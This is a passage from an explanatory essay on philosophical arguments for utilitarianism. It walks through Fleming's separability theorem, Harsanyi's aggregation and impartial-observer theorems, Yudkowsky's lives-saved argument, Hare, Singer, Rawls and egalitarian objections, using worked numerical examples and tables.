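Fleming defended separability by arguing that it lets us ignore what we cannot know about people we cannot affect, such as Martians or Earthlings in the far future. He and Harsanyi both stressed that a person can be affected without their income changing. If Cat feels poorer because Bob has become richer, Cat is affected, and separability does not require us to ignore her. Egalitarians therefore cannot reject separability by pointing to envy, and have to argue that inequality is bad even when it makes nobody's life worse.

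The theorem rules out that sort of egalitarianism, but it doesn't establish utilitarianism. Its units measure moral value, not welfare. A utilitarian assigns one, two, three and four units to welfare levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4, while a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of people's welfare assigns them to levels of 1, 4, 9 and 16. Both views satisfy separability. So does the view of a parent who counts their own child's welfare ten times, because the theorem doesn't require equal weights.

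Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention a principle from the economist Eric Maskin that would rule out the prioritarian's view. It says that the ranking of two outcomes should not change if we multiply everyone's welfare by the same positive number and add the same constant. The square-root view ranks (4, 4) and (9, 1) equally. If we add 5 to everyone's welfare, it prefers (14, 6) to (9, 9), which violates the principle. But prioritarians can say that priority should work this way, since the worst-off person is no longer so badly off, so the principle needs a defence that doesn't assume they are wrong.

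A more recent result treats futures and people in parallel, roughly as Goetz wanted. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) allows population size to vary and does not assume expected utility theory for individuals or society. It derives both sums from two weak dominance conditions, one over risky states and the other over individuals. (Dominance means, roughly, that an option better in every part is better overall.) The condition on individuals is an explicit premise, so it has to be defended separately from the condition on risk.

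### From probabilities to numbers of lives

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a shorter argument in his 2008 essay *Circular Altruism*, later revised as *Feeling Moral*. Suppose we can either save 400 lives for certain or take a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving none. Most people choose the certain 400. Yudkowsky calls this foolish because the gamble saves 450 lives on average (0.9 × 500).

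The multiplication is correct, but 450 is an expected number of lives, and the VNM axioms require maximising expected *utility*. Maximising expected lives saved is equivalent to this only if each life saved adds the same amount of utility. *Feeling Moral* states this premise in parentheses but doesn't argue for it.

An agent can reject the premise and still satisfy every axiom. Let n be the number of lives saved, and suppose that the agent's utility function is

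u(n) = 1 − exp(−n/200)

This function always rises with n, but more and more slowly. The table compares it with simply counting lives, and includes a second gamble from *On expected utility, part 2*, a forum post whose author would rather have a 50% chance of saving five people than save one for certain.

| Option | Expected lives saved | Expected value of 1 − exp(−n/200) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 for certain | 400 | 0.865 |
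| 500 with probability 0.9 | 450 | 0.826 |
| 1 for certain | 1 | 0.005 |
| 5 on a coin toss | 2.5 | 0.012 |

The agent with this function chooses the certain 400 but also accepts the coin toss, so someone can consistently be willing to gamble with a few lives and still reject Yudkowsky's answer.

Yudkowsky also points out that most people choose the gamble when the options are described as 100 certain deaths or a 10% chance of 500 deaths. It is the same choice, so anyone who switches is being inconsistent. But the agent in the table takes the same option under both descriptions. Most people are making some mistake, and it may be switching rather than choosing to save 400 people for certain.

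This agent's values are coherent but hard to defend morally. The 401st person saved counts for less than a seventh as much as the first, though their life is surely worth just as much to them. Over a hundred independent choices like Yudkowsky's, the agent would play safe every time and save 40,000 people. Always gambling would save 45,000 on average, with less than one chance in a thousand of saving fewer than 40,000.

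The linear premise is less attractive in other cases. Skeptic Ink's *Orbital Altruism* (2015) multiplies Yudkowsky's numbers by ten and makes the 5,000 people at risk the only humans left apart from the person choosing. Losing all of them would also end the species. Someone who thinks this makes their loss more than ten times as bad as losing 1,000 people, rather than five times as bad, should refuse the gamble.

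*Feeling Moral* makes the same leap when it claims that anyone who thinks hiccups are at all bad must, to avoid incoherence, accept that enough hiccups would be worse than one person being torn apart by sharks. Suppose that n hiccups have a badness of n/(n + 1) and the shark attack has a badness of 1,000. Each extra hiccup makes things worse, but their total badness never reaches 1. An agent who minimises expected badness with these values still satisfies all four axioms.

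Continuity does require this agent to trade hiccups against a *probability* of the shark attack. One hiccup is exactly as bad as a 1 in 2,000 chance of the attack. But to trade hiccups against an attack that is sure to happen, we have to assume that 2,000 people's hiccups are 2,000 times as bad as one person's. Separability and equal weight would support that assumption, but the VNM axioms do not.

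There is a better argument for the gamble if chance decides which 400 of the 500 people survive under the safe option. Each person then has an 80% chance of surviving under the safe option and a 90% chance under the gamble, so everyone's prospects are better under the gamble. Harsanyi's best-known theorem relies on a principle about this kind of unanimity.

### Hare's argument from the meaning of "ought"

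The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare tried to get from one person's preferences to everybody's by analysing moral language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he held that moral judgements are *prescriptive* and *universalisable*. On this view, anyone who sincerely says "I ought to do this" is committed to doing it and to making the same judgement about every relevantly similar case, no matter who is in which position.

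Suppose A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. B can want to imprison A without inconsistency. But if B says "I ought to imprison A", B must accept that C ought to imprison B. Even if B owed nothing, the judgement would still apply to the imaginary case in which B is in A's position.

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare allowed that a "fanatic" could escape by believing so firmly in harsh treatment for debtors that they would accept it for themselves. *Moral Thinking* (1981) tries to block this escape. To imagine being A, B has to imagine having A's preferences, and Hare argued that thinking of that person as "me" already involves giving those preferences weight as one's own. B does this for everyone involved and then chooses the way a prudent person chooses among their own conflicting desires, so the fanatic's ideal becomes one preference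 among many.

For example, suppose someone wants to practise the drums with a strength of 4, while two neighbours want quiet with strengths of 3 and 2. By imagining all three positions, the drummer acquires preferences with a total strength of 4 for playing and 5 against, and so ought not to play.

But equal consideration leads to this answer only with a further assumption. The drummer could take each preference equally seriously and then follow the strongest, which means playing. In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), Hare says only that giving equal weight to equal interests "seems to mean" maximising total benefit. He also suggests asking what one would want if one had to occupy everybody's situation in random order. But someone who had to live two lives might prefer two decent ones to one splendid life and one wretched one, even if the totals were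 the same.

The encyclopedia also doubts whether so much can follow from the meaning of the word "I". If I were Napoleon, I would want to win at Waterloo, but it is not clear that I must therefore want Napoleon to win in the imaginary case where I am him. Hare also had to accept that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, it ought to be satisfied. He replied that no actual Nazi had a desire that intense, and that ordinary moral intuitions are no guide to such fantastic cases.

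Hare conceded that people can avoid his argument by declining to make moral judgements. An egoist who satisfies the VNM axioms and never says "ought" makes no logical mistake. So even if the argument works, it gives only people who already care about morality a reason to maximise the total rather than their own share.

### What Singer's pond requires

Peter Singer, who studied under Hare, made a similar argument in *Practical Ethics* (1979). He argued that people who start from their own interests and then take a universal point of view must count everyone's interests equally, which leads them to utilitarianism, at least as a starting position. His most famous essay relies on much weaker premises.

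Singer wrote "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" in 1971, when nine million refugees from East Bengal needed food and shelter. Its central principle is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it (Giving What We Can, *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*). So anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. Singer argues that the child's distance from us makes no difference, whether ten yards or ten thousand miles, under "any principle of impartiality, universalizability, equality, or whatever". He also argues that it makes no difference whether other people could help.

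Singer's argument requires impartiality about distance, the premise that suffering and death are bad, and a rough way of comparing losses to different people. It doesn't require the VNM axioms, since nothing in it depends on how we rank lotteries. Nor does it require welfarism or consequentialism, because Singer counts "doing something that is wrong in itself" among the sacrifices that could excuse us from helping. *Peter Singer’s ‘Famine, Affluence, and Morality’* points out that people who reject utilitarianism could accept every premise.

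It also does not require adding up small benefits until they outweigh a large loss, since a child's life outweighs muddy clothes on its own. A weaker version of the principle requires us to give up only what is not morally significant. This would still change most affluent people's lives, but unlike utilitarianism, it would not require them to give up something important whenever others would gain slightly more.

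### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons when they take a principle that makes sense for one person and apply it to a whole society. It may be rational to have a painful operation now to avoid worse pain next year, because the person who suffers is also the one who benefits. If one person has the pain and somebody else gets the benefit, the total may be the same, but nothing compensates the person who suffered.

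Sen and Williams similarly complain that adding up utilities discards all information about who has what, so people matter only in the way individual petrol tanks matter to a country's total petrol consumption.

The objection seriously weakens Goetz's argument, which treats other people as one's own alternative futures, and Hare's thought experiment about living everyone's life. It has less force against Fleming's theorem, which weighs one person's gain against another's loss without merging Ann, Bob and Cat into one person. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk see separability as a form of ethical individualism because only the people affected count.

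Hare himself replied that giving equal weight to everyone's equal interests is what it means to be just between them. He added that utilitarians, though they do not value equality for its own sake, have good reason to favour a fairly equal distribution of goods, because extra money benefits the rich less than the poor and inequality causes envy and hatred.

Utilitarians can also point out that every plausible morality sometimes imposes losses on some people for the sake of others. A morality that never did so could let one person's mild inconvenience block the rescue of a thousand. The fact that people are separate cannot rule out all such trade-offs, though it may be a reason to give more weight to those who would end up worst off. Prioritarians give them more weight but still add up a number for each person. Critics who reject every sum of this kind must reject one of Fleming's premises,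 most likely separability, and explain why Cat's coconuts should affect a choice between Ann and Bob.

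## Harsanyi's argument that rational and benevolent choice must add up utilities

An egalitarian can escape Fleming's theorem by denying separability. Harsanyi's argument is harder to escape, because it reaches a sum without assuming separability. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) assumed instead that we rank lotteries rationally, both for each person and overall, and that the overall ranking follows everyone's interests when they agree. These assumptions imply that the overall ranking is a weighted sum of people's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this argument may well have been the twentieth century's greatest advance in ethics. They suspect philosophers have neglected it because the usual presentations involve difficult mathematics.

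### The aggregation theorem

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed, finite group of people and a finite set of outcomes. Each person has a ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person, and there is one further ranking by how good they are overall. The theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking satisfies the VNM axioms.
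2. The overall ranking satisfies the VNM axioms.
3. *Ex ante Pareto*: if lottery A is at least as good as lottery B for everyone, A is at least as good overall. If A is also better for someone, A is better overall.

"Ex ante" means "beforehand". The principle compares people's prospects before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out.

Now choose any utility functions that represent the n people's rankings, and write EU₁(L) for the expected utility of lottery L to the first person, and so on. According to the theorem, there are positive weights a₁, a₂, …, aₙ such that one lottery is better overall than another exactly when it has a higher value of

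W(L) = a₁·EU₁(L) + a₂·EU₂(L) + … + aₙ·EUₙ(L)

Harsanyi wrote about the preferences of the people affected and the "moral preferences" of someone judging impartially. Greaves, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow Broome in writing instead about what is good for people and what is good overall, but the mathematics is the same.

In an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi defends the second premise by saying that we should be at least as rational about the common interest as about our own. He calls the Pareto premise "very weak and hardly objectionable". Its appeal is that it gives no weight to the interests of a state or a culture apart from those of people. None of the three premises involves adding one person's utility to another's.

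### Ann, Bob and a coin toss

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use another fruit example to show where the sum comes from. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so both their scales run from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Suppose an apple has a utility of 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry 0.3 for Bob. How good is it overall if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry?

The overall ranking satisfies the axioms, so it has a utility scale too. Let this moral scale run from 0, when both people get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. We want to find x, the moral utility of an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob. We also need w, the moral utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and v, the moral utility of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob. Suppose w and v are both 0.5.

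In one outcome, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut. For Ann, an apple is as good as a 0.6 chance of a banana and a 0.4 chance of a coconut. Bob gets a coconut either way, so replacing Ann's apple with that gamble is neither better nor worse for either of them. By ex ante Pareto, it is therefore neither better nor worse overall. The gamble has a moral utility of 0.6 × w + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, so the original outcome does too. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob has a moral utility of 0.3 × v = 0.15.

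Next, compare two gambles on a fair coin:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Ann gets an apple, Bob gets a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Anti-correlated | Ann gets an apple, Bob gets a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob gets a strawberry |

In both gambles, Ann has a one-half chance of an apple and Bob has a one-half chance of a strawberry. Each gets a coconut otherwise. The gambles are equally good for each person, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall.

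The correlated gamble has a moral utility of 0.5x + 0.5 × 0, or 0.5x. The anti-correlated gamble has a moral utility of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.225. These must be equal, so x = 0.45. With letters in place of numbers, where a is Ann's utility for the apple and s is Bob's for the strawberry, the same steps give

x = aw + sv

The crucial step is the swap between the two gambles. We want to evaluate the outcome in which both people get their fruit, which appears only in the correlated gamble. In the anti-correlated gamble at most one person gets their fruit, and we already know what each of those outcomes is worth. Ex ante Pareto permits the swap because only each person's own chances matter under it, not whether Ann's luck coincides with Bob's. The plus sign then comes from averaging over heads and tails, as expected utility theory requires.

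This derivation assumes that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob. Harsanyi's proof relied on a similar assumption, which he did not state until 1992, although Michael Resnik had pointed it out in 1983. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider the assumption harmless because ethical theories can cover merely possible cases. The theorem also holds without it, but then more than one set of weights may work. For example, if Ann and Bob had identical tastes and always received the same fruit, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give the same ranking as equal weights.

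### Making the weights equal

Giving both people bananas has a moral utility of 1, which the formula gives as w + v, so the two weights must add up to 1, but they need not be equal. If w were 0.9 and v were 0.1, the apple and strawberry would have a moral utility of 0.57, and Ann's tastes would largely determine what counts as good.

To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a *principle of impartiality*: an outcome becomes neither better nor worse if people swap their levels of well-being. Suppose a banana makes Ann exactly as well off as it makes Bob, and likewise for a coconut. Then giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut is as good as the reverse, so w = v = 0.5.

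The general argument is nearly as short. Choose utility scales for Ann and Bob with the weights already built in, so that overall good is the plain sum. For any two levels of well-being k and m, impartiality requires

u_Ann(k) + u_Bob(m) = u_Ann(m) + u_Bob(k)

Rearranging gives u_Bob(m) − u_Ann(m) = u_Bob(k) − u_Ann(k). The two scales therefore differ by the same constant at every level, and that constant drops out whenever we compare outcomes. This step requires us to compare how well off different people are, and it leaves open whether the numbers being added measure well-being.

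Other results determine the weights differently. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) starts from Harsanyi's theorem and adds axioms that lead to *relative utilitarianism*, which rescales everyone's utilities to the same range before adding them. The fruit example is a small case of this, since both scales run from 0 to 1 and the weights are equal.

### Agents who escape the theorem

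Harsanyi's 1955 proof used a weaker Pareto premise than the one above, requiring only that two lotteries be equally good overall whenever they are equally good for everyone. D'Aspremont and Mongin explain in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that this premise allows some people's weights to be zero or even negative. Strengthening it makes all the weights positive, and adding an anonymity condition, similar to impartiality, makes them equal.

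The table applies these conditions to six agents, most of them from earlier sections. In it, two people have welfare w₁ and w₂, and each is better off when their own expected welfare is higher.

| Agent | Utility function | Indifferent between lotteries that are equally good for everyone? | Satisfies ex ante Pareto in full? | Impartial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | w₁ | Yes | No | No |
| Sadist | −(w₁ + w₂) | Yes | No | Yes |
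| Parent of the first person | 10w₁ + w₂ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | w₁ + w₂, minus half the gap between them | No | No | Yes |
| Stamp collector | Number of stamps | No | No | Yes |
| Utilitarian | w₁ + w₂ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sadist passes Harsanyi's original test by giving each person's utility a weight of −1. The stamp collector is impartial only in the sense that swapping people's welfare leaves the number of stamps unchanged.

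All six agents satisfy the VNM axioms. Harsanyi's theorem does not show that the first five are irrational, because each rejects ex ante Pareto or impartiality, and rationality requires neither. Someone who maximises expected utility but has no interest in ranking outcomes by how good they are for people can accept the proof without changing how they choose.

Harsanyi did not claim otherwise. He thought that everyone has *personal preferences*, which guide everyday behaviour and usually favour oneself and one's family and friends, and *moral preferences*, which give everyone's interests the same weight. In his view, people have access to their moral preferences only in the "possibly very rare" moments when they force themselves to be impartial, and those preferences may have little influence on what they do. His theorem describes what moral preferences must be like. It needs expected utility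 theory, since without the second premise the moral ranking could take many other forms, but expected utility theory does not supply the benevolence.

### Choosing a society without knowing one's place in it

In 1953, Harsanyi had published a different argument for adding up utilities. He imagined a millionaire who prefers capitalism because socialism would probably turn millionaires into badly paid minor officials. This may be a sensible preference, but nobody would call it a moral judgement. It would be a moral judgement if he preferred capitalism while assuming he had an equal chance of having any position in either society.

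The *impartial-observer theorem* assumes that one lottery is better than another exactly when a rational and sympathetic observer would prefer it, given an equal chance of taking anyone's place. "Rational" means that the observer satisfies the VNM axioms. "Sympathetic" means that an observer certain to take Ann's place, along with her tastes and other traits, would prefer whatever is better for Ann.

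To such an observer, an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob amounts to a coin toss between having an apple as Ann and having a strawberry as Bob. If U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ are the observer's utilities for each of the n positions in a society, its expected utility is

(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n

So the observer prefers the society with the highest average utility. For a fixed number of people, this is also the society with the highest total.

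John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice*, where people choose principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own place in it. But Rawls did not let them use probabilities, and concluded that they would follow the *maximin* rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose one society has three positions with utilities of 9, 6 and 3, and another has three positions that each have a utility of 4. Harsanyi's observer chooses the unequal society, because its average utility is 6 rather than 4. Under maximin, the equal society is better, because its worst position has a utility of 4 rather than 3. This would still be true if the unequal society had a million positions and all but the worst had a utility of 100.

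Harsanyi considered maximin "highly irrational". It violates the continuity axiom, because under maximin a gamble that might end in the worst outcome is never better than a safe middling one, however small the risk. Rawls did not propose it for everyday life, but he thought the special features of this choice, such as the danger of ending up in an intolerable position, justified extreme caution. An observer who maximises expected utility can also give terrible outcomes a lot of weight, by assigning them very low utilities. The need for caution does not justify ignoring everyone except the worst off when even the worst position is comfortable.

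Rawls's complaint about the separateness of persons has more force here. Harsanyi's observer treats other people's lives as futures the observer might have, and somebody could ask why we should distribute benefits among people who each have only one life in the way we would gamble over whose life to lead. The complaint has less force against the aggregation theorem, since nobody in it has to imagine being anyone else. Ann and Bob each have their own prospects, and we need only agree with them when they agree with each other.

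### Equal chances and unequal results

A case that the economist Roger Myerson published in 1981, which *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* discusses, makes the Pareto premise look less innocent. The numbers are welfare levels, and a fair coin decides between the columns:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
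| Apart | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |

Both people have the same chances in both gambles, so by ex ante Pareto the gambles are equally good. But Apart is certain to produce inequality, and Together is certain not to. The egalitarian in the table of agents gives Together an expected value of 1 and Apart 0.5. This objection from inequality is *ex post*, meaning that it concerns how things turn out rather than people's prospects beforehand. The swap in the derivation of Harsanyi's theorem has the same structure, so the objection applies directly to it.

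Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve developed the objection in their 2013 essay "Decide as you would with full information!". Greaves reports that they derive a conflict between ex ante Pareto and two other principles. One is the *Pigou–Dalton condition*, roughly that moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one improves an outcome if the total stays the same. The other, reflected in the essay's title, is that if we can tell which option we would choose once we knew all the facts, we should choose it now.

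Suppose we can give Ann and Bob 4 units of welfare each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other nothing. An egalitarian prefers the equal split to either result of the toss, and so would choose it if they knew how the coin would land. It seems perverse to choose the toss merely because we do not yet know who would win. Yet Ann and Bob each have an expected welfare of 5 with the toss and only 4 with the equal split. If expected welfare determines how good a prospect is for them, choosing the equal split is worse for both.

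Defenders of ex ante Pareto can ask on whose behalf we would be refusing the coin toss, since Ann and Bob would both want it. Egalitarians answer that we already know one of them will lose badly and have grounds for complaint. It would be strange if that complaint counted for nothing just because we did not know who would make it.

Neither side can win this argument without relying on its view of equality. A utilitarian can accept the information principle, because they rank both (10, 0) and (0, 10) above (4, 4) and so would choose the coin toss with or without full information. The principle conflicts with ex ante Pareto only for people who already think that inequality makes an outcome worse even when it is worse for nobody. They have a principled reason to reject ex ante Pareto, so Harsanyi cannot use it to refute them. But they must also accept sometimes choosing prospects that are worse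 for everyone, which is harder to accept than the consequences of rejecting separability.

Some prioritarians also reject the principle for prospects while keeping it for outcomes that are certain. Suppose they value each person's final welfare by its square root and then take the expectation. If Ann is the only person affected, they will prefer a certain 4 to a coin toss between 10 and 0, as the earlier agent with a square-root function did. If Ann's prospects are as good for her as her expected welfare, the coin toss is better for her, and they are refusing it. This is harder to defend than the egalitarian's refusal, because a concern for equality can't justify it when only one person is affected.

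Other critics question whether the overall ranking should satisfy the independence axiom. Peter Diamond's well-known objection concerns the fairness of giving people a chance.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Greaves also reports Mongin and d'Aspremont's objection that people may be the best authorities on their own tastes, but their beliefs about the facts do not deserve the same deference. If ex ante Pareto requires us to respect whatever everybody prefers, that includes preferences that rest on mistakes.

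Suppose a village is voting on a new road, which will either bring shops or leave the village quiet. Ann gives shops a utility of 1 and quiet a utility of 0, and Bob does the reverse. Without the road, each has a utility of 0.6. Ann thinks there is a 90% chance that the road will bring shops, and Bob thinks there is a 90% chance that it will not. Each therefore expects a utility of 0.9 from the road, and both vote for it.

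If the real probability of shops is p, Ann's expected utility from the road is p and Bob's is 1 − p. These add up to 1, while doing without the road gives a total of 1.2, so the road cannot be a good bet for both of them, whatever p is. They both favour the road only because they disagree both about what they want and about what will happen. Economists call this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*.

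*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) describes results by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and by Mongin in the 1990s, about a society whose members maximise expected utility with different probabilities. If the society must also maximise expected utility and always respect unanimous preferences, it has to follow the preferences of a single person. This is because adding Ann's expected utility to Bob's gives Ann's tastes more influence in the futures she thinks likely, and Bob's more influence in the futures he thinks likely. No single set of probabilities combined with a single utility function can reproduce that pattern. The paper adds a new impossibility theorem, which shows that the problem largely persists even if the society can handle people's beliefs more flexibly.

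One reply is to apply the Pareto principle only to lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts, such as tosses of a fair coin. Ann and Bob's vote for the road would then carry no special authority, but Harsanyi's theorem would still follow, because its derivation uses only agreed probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) tries another restriction. It describes two politicians whose agreement is spurious even though they share the same set of probabilities, and avoids the problem by respecting a form of unanimity only when people also have the same tastes.

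Broome's version of the theorem avoids the objection. If the individual rankings are about what is good for people rather than what they prefer, we can use the same probabilities for everyone. The road is then not better for both Ann and Bob, even if they both think it is. But this reading gives up some of the democratic appeal of the Pareto principle, because we would no longer defer to what people want, and somebody would have to decide which probabilities to use.

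### How much of expected utility theory the argument needs

Harsanyi's premises apply expected utility theory to every person and to society as a whole. Several theorems establish similar conclusions from much weaker premises, so it is harder to counter his argument by attacking the VNM axioms.

The 2023 theorem on social and individual dominance includes a short proof of separability that shows how this works. The egalitarian in the earlier sections preferred (4, 4) to (3, 6) but changed sides when a third person had 10. With the third person at 4, the original preference stands, since (4, 4, 4) is worth 12 and (3, 6, 4) only 11.5. Now consider three gambles on a fair coin:

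| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| F | (4, 4, 4) | (4, 4, 10) |
| G | (3, 6, 4) | (4, 4, 10) |
| H | (4, 4, 4) | (3, 6, 10) |

F is better than G by the egalitarian's standards, because it is better on heads and the same on tails. H is better than F, because it is the same on heads and better on tails. So H is better than G. But G and H give everybody the same chances. In both, the first person gets 3 or 4, the second gets 4 or 6, and the third gets 4 or 10, each with probability one-half.

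The egalitarian therefore has to give up one of two principles. The first is that one gamble is better than another if it is better in some state of the world and no worse in any other. The second, *anteriority*, is that two gambles are equally good if they give each person exactly the same chances. Anteriority is much weaker than ex ante Pareto because it does not apply if anyone's chances differ between the gambles. Most egalitarians will reject anteriority, since it implies that Together and Apart are equally good.

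The same paper has a second theorem that avoids assuming anteriority by letting the size of the population vary:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann never exists, Bob 7 |
| Second | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Ann never exists, Bob 1 |

Bob is the only person sure to exist. The second gamble gives him 9 or 1 instead of 7 or 1 and makes no difference to Ann, so the theorem's main premise implies that it is better. Average utilitarians have to disagree, because the expected average is 4 in the first gamble and 3 in the second. The premise does not settle the choice between Together and Apart, because it applies only when one reshuffling of heads and tails works for everyone who is sure to exist. But combined with the paper's other premises, it yields a sum over people that makes Together and Apart equally good. Egalitarians still have to reject one of the premises, but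 they can't object that the premise about individuals assumed the answer to Myerson's case.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, go further and drop completeness, continuity and independence. They begin with one ranking of prospects that applies to everyone, so comparisons between people are built in from the start. Besides anteriority, they assume:

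- *Reduction to prospects*: if two lotteries guarantee that everyone ends up equally well off, we should rank them by how good they are for each person.
- *Two-stage anonymity*: in any branch of a lottery, swapping people's positions makes no difference to how good the lottery is.

Suppose Ann is certain to have 10 and Bob is certain to have nothing. We can think of this as a coin toss that leads to (10, 0) on both heads and tails. By two-stage anonymity, it is just as good if tails leads to (0, 10) instead. Each person now has equal chances of 10 and 0. By anteriority, this lottery is as good as a coin toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0), which gives each person the same chances. Ann and Bob are certain to be equally well off in that second lottery, so by reduction to prospects we can rank it by how good equal chances of 10 and 0 would be for one person.

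In general, we should rank societies as we would for somebody with an equal chance of being anyone in them. Harsanyi's impartial observer ranks them this way, but McCarthy and colleagues derive the ranking from principles about people's actual prospects, so they don't need to claim that morality is a matter of choosing in ignorance.

The conclusion depends on how individuals should evaluate risk, so it is not yet utilitarian. Suppose that the best prospect for a person is always the one with the smallest chance of the worst outcome, with ties settled by the next-worst outcome, and so on. A certain 1 is then better than equal chances of 10 and 0, so (1, 1) is better than (10, 0). The resulting social ranking always gives priority to the worst-off person, much as Rawls wanted. It satisfies independence but violates continuity. Rankings of prospects that violate independence lead to social views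 that economists usually regard as egalitarian.

McCarthy and colleagues call all these views "quasi utilitarian" and reserve "utilitarian" for those that satisfy independence. If we add a strong Pareto principle, an assumption about people's interests that also covers prospects that cannot be ranked, we get most of independence back, and with it a representation in terms of expected total utility. (The utilities may need several dimensions when continuity or completeness fails.) So under these assumptions, rejecting independence conflicts with respecting every unanimous improvement in people's prospects.

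### If the Pareto premise is only nearly true

Recent work also weakens the Pareto premise. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) extends Harsanyi's theorem to people who each have a set of utility functions. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) keeps one function per person and asks what happens if the overall ranking sometimes violates ex ante Pareto, but only slightly.

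Let u₀ be the moral utility function, and let ε be a positive number. Nascimento assumes that whenever lottery x is at least as good as lottery y for everyone,

u₀(x) ≥ u₀(y) − ε

The overall ranking may then place y above x, but by at most ε. Nascimento proves that u₀ is always within ε/2 of some weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant. As ε shrinks to zero, the result becomes Harsanyi's theorem.

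For example, suppose that Ann's and Bob's welfare can range only from 0 to 1, so the egalitarian's values range from 0 to 2. The egalitarian's worst violation is Myerson's case, where they value Together at 1 and Apart at 0.5, although both people have the same chances in each. This makes ε 0.5, so by Nascimento's theorem the egalitarian's values must stay within 0.25 of a weighted sum plus a constant. They do, because half the gap between Ann's and Bob's welfare is always between 0 and 0.5, so the egalitarian's value is never more than 0.25 away from w₁ + w₂ − 0.25.

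This strengthens Harsanyi's argument against people who accept ex ante Pareto as a good approximation but allow small exceptions, since their overall ranking must be approximately a weighted sum of utilities. It has little force against a committed egalitarian. An error of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 2 is large enough to reverse many choices, and someone who objects to inequality more strongly than this egalitarian will have a larger ε, so their ranking can differ more from any weighted sum.

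## Whether a sum of utilities is a sum of welfare

If Harsanyi's premises are true and we should also be impartial, then one outcome is better than another exactly when the sum of everyone's utilities is higher. Utilitarians, however, want to add up everyone's *welfare*. Harsanyi derives utilities from rankings of lotteries, and neither his premises nor his proof involves amounts of welfare. So the theorem supports utilitarianism only if ranking outcomes by total utility always gives the same order as ranking them by total welfare.

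The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that a sum of utilities need not be a sum of welfare, and John Weymark later developed the argument. Daskal (2015) notes in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* that Broome calls it the "standard objection" to Harsanyi.

### A curve between welfare and utility

Let w be a person's welfare, and let u be the utility function that represents how good lotteries are for that person. A better life has more of both, so w and u always rank lives in the same order. But Greaves explains that they may space those lives differently, and nothing in expected utility theory rules this out.

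Suppose that u = √w, and take three lives with welfare levels of 0, 2.5 and 10. Their utilities are 0, 1.58 and 3.16. The middle life is a quarter of the way up the welfare scale but halfway up the utility scale, so it is exactly as good for someone as a coin toss between the worst life and the best.

The table compares three utility functions. In each row, the same function applies to both Ann and Bob.

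| Utility function | Sum for (5, 5) | Sum for (10, 0) | Expected utility of a certain 5 for Ann | Expected utility for Ann of a coin toss between 10 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| √w | 4.47 | 3.16 | 2.24 | 1.58 |
| w² | 50 | 100 | 25 | 50 |

All three functions satisfy Harsanyi's premises and impartiality, but only the sum of w is utilitarian. Both outcomes contain 10 units of welfare, so a utilitarian considers them equally good. The equal outcome is better under the sum of √w, and the unequal one is better under the sum of w².

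The sum of square roots is the prioritarian view from earlier sections. Broome writes the general formula for such views as

G = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + f(w₃) + …

where f rises with welfare, but more and more slowly. This is different from the familiar point that an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Utilitarians can accept that point, because it concerns how much welfare money brings and not how much that welfare matters.

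The table also shows that each function implies the same attitude to inequality as to risk. Ann's expected utility from the coin toss is always half the sum for (10, 0), and her utility from a certain 5 is always half the sum for (5, 5). So if the equal outcome is better for society, the safe option must be better for Ann. The two attitudes are also equally strong. With √w, (10, 0) is only as good as (2.5, 2.5), and the coin toss is only as good for Ann as a certain 2.5. It is therefore worth sacrificing up to half the total welfare to achieve equality, and up to half of Ann's expected welfare to avoid the risk.

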